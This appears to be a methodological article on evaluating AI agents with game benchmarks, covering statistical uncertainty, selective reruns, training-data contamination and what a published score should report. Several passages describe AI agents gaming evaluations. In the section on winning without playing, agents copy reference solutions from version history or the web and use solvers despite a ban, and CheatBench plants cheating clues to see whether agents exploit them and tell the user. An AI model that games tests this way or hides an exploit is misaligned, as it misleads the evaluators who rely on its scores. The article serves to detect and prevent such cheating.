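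The uncertainty is much larger with few tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 11 of the 16 tasks (68.75%) in LongPuzzleBench without code, with one attempt at each. The standard 95% interval is 41% to 89%. GPT-6-Sol solved 13, with an interval of 54% to 96%. Suppose the agents' results differed on only two tasks, and GPT-6-Sol solved both. If the agents were equally good, there would still be a 50% chance that the same agent solved both.

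With 110 successes in 160 tasks, the interval would shrink to between 61% and 76%. That is about a third as wide, with ten times as many tasks. Playing the same 16 tasks ten times would take less work than writing 144 new ones, but it would mostly show how reliable the agent is on those 16.

### Keeping the better run

Suppose an agent scores 100 on a game half the time and 60 the other half, so its true average is 80. If the tester reruns any game that scores below 80 and keeps the higher result, the agent ends up with 60 only when both runs score 60, which happens one time in four. Its average reported score is therefore 90. The average would also be 90 if the tester kept the rerun's score whatever it was, so rerunning only the low-scoring games is enough to inflate the result.

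The scores that Zeng and colleagues published for Schema, their program-writing harness, can be used to estimate how much such a rule could raise an overall benchmark score. With Claude Opus 4.8, Schema scored 86.1 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and six of the 25 games scored below 80. If a rerun of each of those six were equally likely to score 20 points higher or 20 points lower, keeping the better result would add an average of 10 points per rerun game. That would raise the overall score by 2.4 points without any change in the agent.

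A single run can also mislead when nobody is trying to raise the score. Zeng and colleagues ran every DiG-bench setting three times with GPT-6 Astra. At medium effort, the basic harness won 11 of the 21 games in the run they feature, but it averaged 8.7 over the three runs. The published average and spread fit only runs of 11, 9 and 6, so the featured run was the basic harness's best. Schema led by 8 games in that run but by 10.6 on average. At maximum effort, the featured run was Schema's best, with all 21 games won, compared with 20 in each of the other two.

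Some testers count the best of several attempts openly, as Epoch AI does with the better of two playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers. The opposite approach is to count a task only if the agent succeeds every time. If an agent wins with probability p on each independent try, then over k tries

chance of at least one win = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of winning every time = p^k

An agent that gets out of Corridor in 60% of its runs has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 22% chance of succeeding in all three.

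Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, report both measures for 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Each model tried every task 20 times, always from a fresh copy of the records:

| Model | Success on one try | At least one success in 20 | Success on all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

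Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single tries and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. It led Kimi-K3 by 9 points on the first measure and 30 points on the second. Kimi-K3 completed 18% of the tasks all 20 times, 76% only some of the time and 6% never. If every task had been equally hard for Kimi-K3, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row.

The better measure depends on how much harm a failed attempt does. If a program can check the result and a failure does no damage, one success in 20 may be enough for a user. A failed refund attempt can change the wrong customer's account, so consistency matters more there.

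### Games the model may already know

Players have shared walkthroughs of famous games for decades, so a model's web training data may include them. All 25 games in *TextQuests* are commercial text adventures from the publisher Infocom. An agent that can recall a walkthrough can identify dead ends before its first move. But training on a walkthrough doesn't guarantee that a model can use it, since none of the 18 models in the July 2025 results finished a game without hints.

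*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes two ways to check whether a model has seen a test. The first is to show a base model (one that hasn't had its final training) a few examples from a benchmark and let it continue. Some of the four models in the study wrote out other complete test questions with their answers. The second is to change the task so that the remembered answer is wrong. The paper cites audits in which, in 23% of its attempts, an agent stated hidden requirements that nobody had given it. The agent kept following them after the testers changed the task to contradict them.

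The second method suits games well. Suppose an agent has memorised the 20 inputs that solve Corridor, and the tester moves the starting position from square 5 to square 6. Five steps left now end one square short of the key. An agent that understands the game will take a sixth step, but one that only replays the memorised inputs will turn round without the key and get stuck at the locked door.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also proposes an adjusted score in which every leaked example counts as wrong but stays in the total. If an agent wins 20 of 25 games and 5 of those wins are on leaked games, its score falls from 80% to 60%. This correction is harsh, because the agent might have won some of those five games without the leak.

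Keeping the games private is the most direct way to prevent leaks. ARC Prize has published only 25 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games. It uses 55 *semi-private* games to test commercial models, with a small risk of leaks because each screen passes through a provider's servers. It keeps another 55 for its contest and shares them with very few partners. To show how little a public score proves, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human play, a method that would fail on a private game because the harness would have no recording to replay.

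GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the official harness. The semi-private games are harder, which is a more likely explanation for most of the gap than leaks of the public games into its training. According to the dates that Zeng and colleagues list, the model's training data ends in February 2026, the month before the benchmark's release, though later stages of training could still have included the games.

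Keeping games private also prevents outsiders from using them. Zeng and colleagues could test Schema only on the public set, so there is no semi-private score to compare with its best score of 99.2%.

A private test set can fail without a leak if its tasks closely resemble public ones. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the digits in a puzzle to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours.

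ARC Prize therefore gave the private games largely different mechanics from the public ones. It also checked new games for similarity by writing programs to solve them. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too alike.

New games prevent models from training on the test only until the games become public. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 have stated training cutoffs of April and May 2026, respectively, after the public games came out, so their training data could include those games. A game language can make replacements easier to produce. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one in which a designer lists the objects, what happens when they touch and how the game ends. For example, a rule might remove a key from the level and give it to the player when the player touches it. Each level is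 a small grid of text characters, so a designer can produce a new one quickly.

The collection has 118 games with up to five levels each. GPT-4o-mini, now long out of date, failed to win 477 of the 540 levels. New levels make a memorised route useless, but the rules may still be familiar, because some of the games are versions of classics such as Sokoban. A tester who generates levels automatically has to check that each one is solvable and about as hard as the level it replaces.

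Another remedy is to replace all the games. *AutoPILOT* (2026) tests its agents on 120 browser games, none of which are in GameWorld, so a harness tuned to GameWorld's 34 games gets no direct advantage. But the new games come from the open web, so a model's training data may include text about them too.

Private games with unfamiliar mechanics offer the best protection for an official ranking. Freshly altered levels are more practical for a test that anyone can repeat, and comparing an agent's scores on the altered and original levels also shows how much it relied on memory.

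An agent can also get its knowledge from earlier runs instead of from training. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels, and that Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using the first agent's manuals. This is good evidence that one model can teach another, but Gemini's score doesn't reflect first-run play, whereas the human baseline comes from people who had no manual.

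### Winning without playing

In June 2026, agents in the AI Village, a project in which models from several companies pursue shared goals on their own computers, spent a week on games. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) includes the organiser's request that they use no code or cheats and choose each move themselves, because many had used solvers instead of playing the previous week. The organiser presented the ban as new, so the earlier use of solvers was arguably not cheating.

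The week's results show why a list of wins needs checking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the published summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. According to it, Claude Opus 4.6 won twelve games, with perfect scores in two old text adventures, Infidel and Colossal Cave. Solvers were banned, but the agent could still have remembered a walkthrough. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed a win at Hunt the Wumpus after an invalid command sent an arrow off at random and it hit the monster. Gemini 2.5 Pro could do almost nothing for a day because its computer had frozen, so that day shouldn't count as a failure at any game.

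Reading hidden information is a more serious problem, as agent benchmarks outside games clearly show. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of two models on four such benchmarks and reports that agents could cheat on all four. In some tasks, agents could copy the reference solution from the project's version history, which was included in the files. In others, they could find the solution on the web. The models' developers removed the history, offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers, and used a judge model and manual review to check their own runs for cheating. They found no significant cheating in those runs, but report evidence of it on public leaderboards.

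*CheatBench* (2026) sets such traps on purpose. In one, an agent has to win a game of chess or Go against another model from a favourable position, and it comes across a clue to a way of cheating. The testers look at what the agent does next and whether it tells the user what it found, but they don't penalise it for finding the clue.

The best defence is to keep the agent away from anything it shouldn't use. When a game passes its exact state to the scoring software, that state is information an agent could use to cheat. *AutoPILOT* sends it to the evaluator through a small program that the agent can't reach. The harness also blocks each game's pause and restart controls, because an agent that could pause a running game would have unlimited time to think. Afterwards, the testers compare every real-time episode with the game's own clock to find any pauses the harness failed to block.

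Replays can expose interference that isolation misses. If the tester feeds the recorded inputs into a clean copy of the game and gets a different result, something other than those inputs affected the run. ARC Prize uses recorded wins and losses to check that its games respond the same way every time. But the tester can't tell from a replay whether a solver or a careful player chose the moves, since both may press the same keys. That requires a record of the agent's tool use, which not every published run has. One *ARC-AGI-3 Replay* page has fields for the model, harness and settings, but no reasoning log.

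A score ceiling only limits the damage from an exploit. RHAE's ceiling stops a level finished through a bug from outweighing all the others, but the agent can still earn 115% for it, more than a player earns by matching the human pace without the bug. A tester who finds such a bug should repair the level and rerun every agent on it.

### What a published score should include

A reader can check a score only if the tester publishes the details of the runs behind it:

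| Detail | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Exact model, reasoning effort, prompts, harness and tools | Whether two scores come from comparable agents |
| Version of the game, levels and random seeds | Whether a second tester is using the same test |
| Definition of an action, limits on actions and time, and rules for pauses and resets | How much play each agent had |
| Every run started, including reruns, exclusions and machine failures | Whether the tester kept only good runs |
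| Training cutoff, hints, and notes or recordings from earlier play | How familiar the game was |
| Scoring formula, result of every run and human baseline | Whether the totals are right and how uncertain they are |
| Replays, tool logs and cost | Whether the agent followed the rules and what it used |

Some projects already publish parts of this list. *AutoPILOT* records a hash of every game file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* ties the office tasks from Li, Ko and colleagues' test to a fixed release and reports machine failures separately instead of counting them against the agent. Karten states in *Continual Harness* that each ARC-AGI-3 game got one run, with no selection among results. *SpeedrunBench* separates agents that start from an existing run from those that start with nothing.

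The result of every run is the most useful item to report, and it takes up little space. For agent B in Corridor, a reader can work out the success rate at any smaller budget from nine action counts and one failure. The reader can also see that, with only ten runs, the 95% interval for its 90% success rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%.
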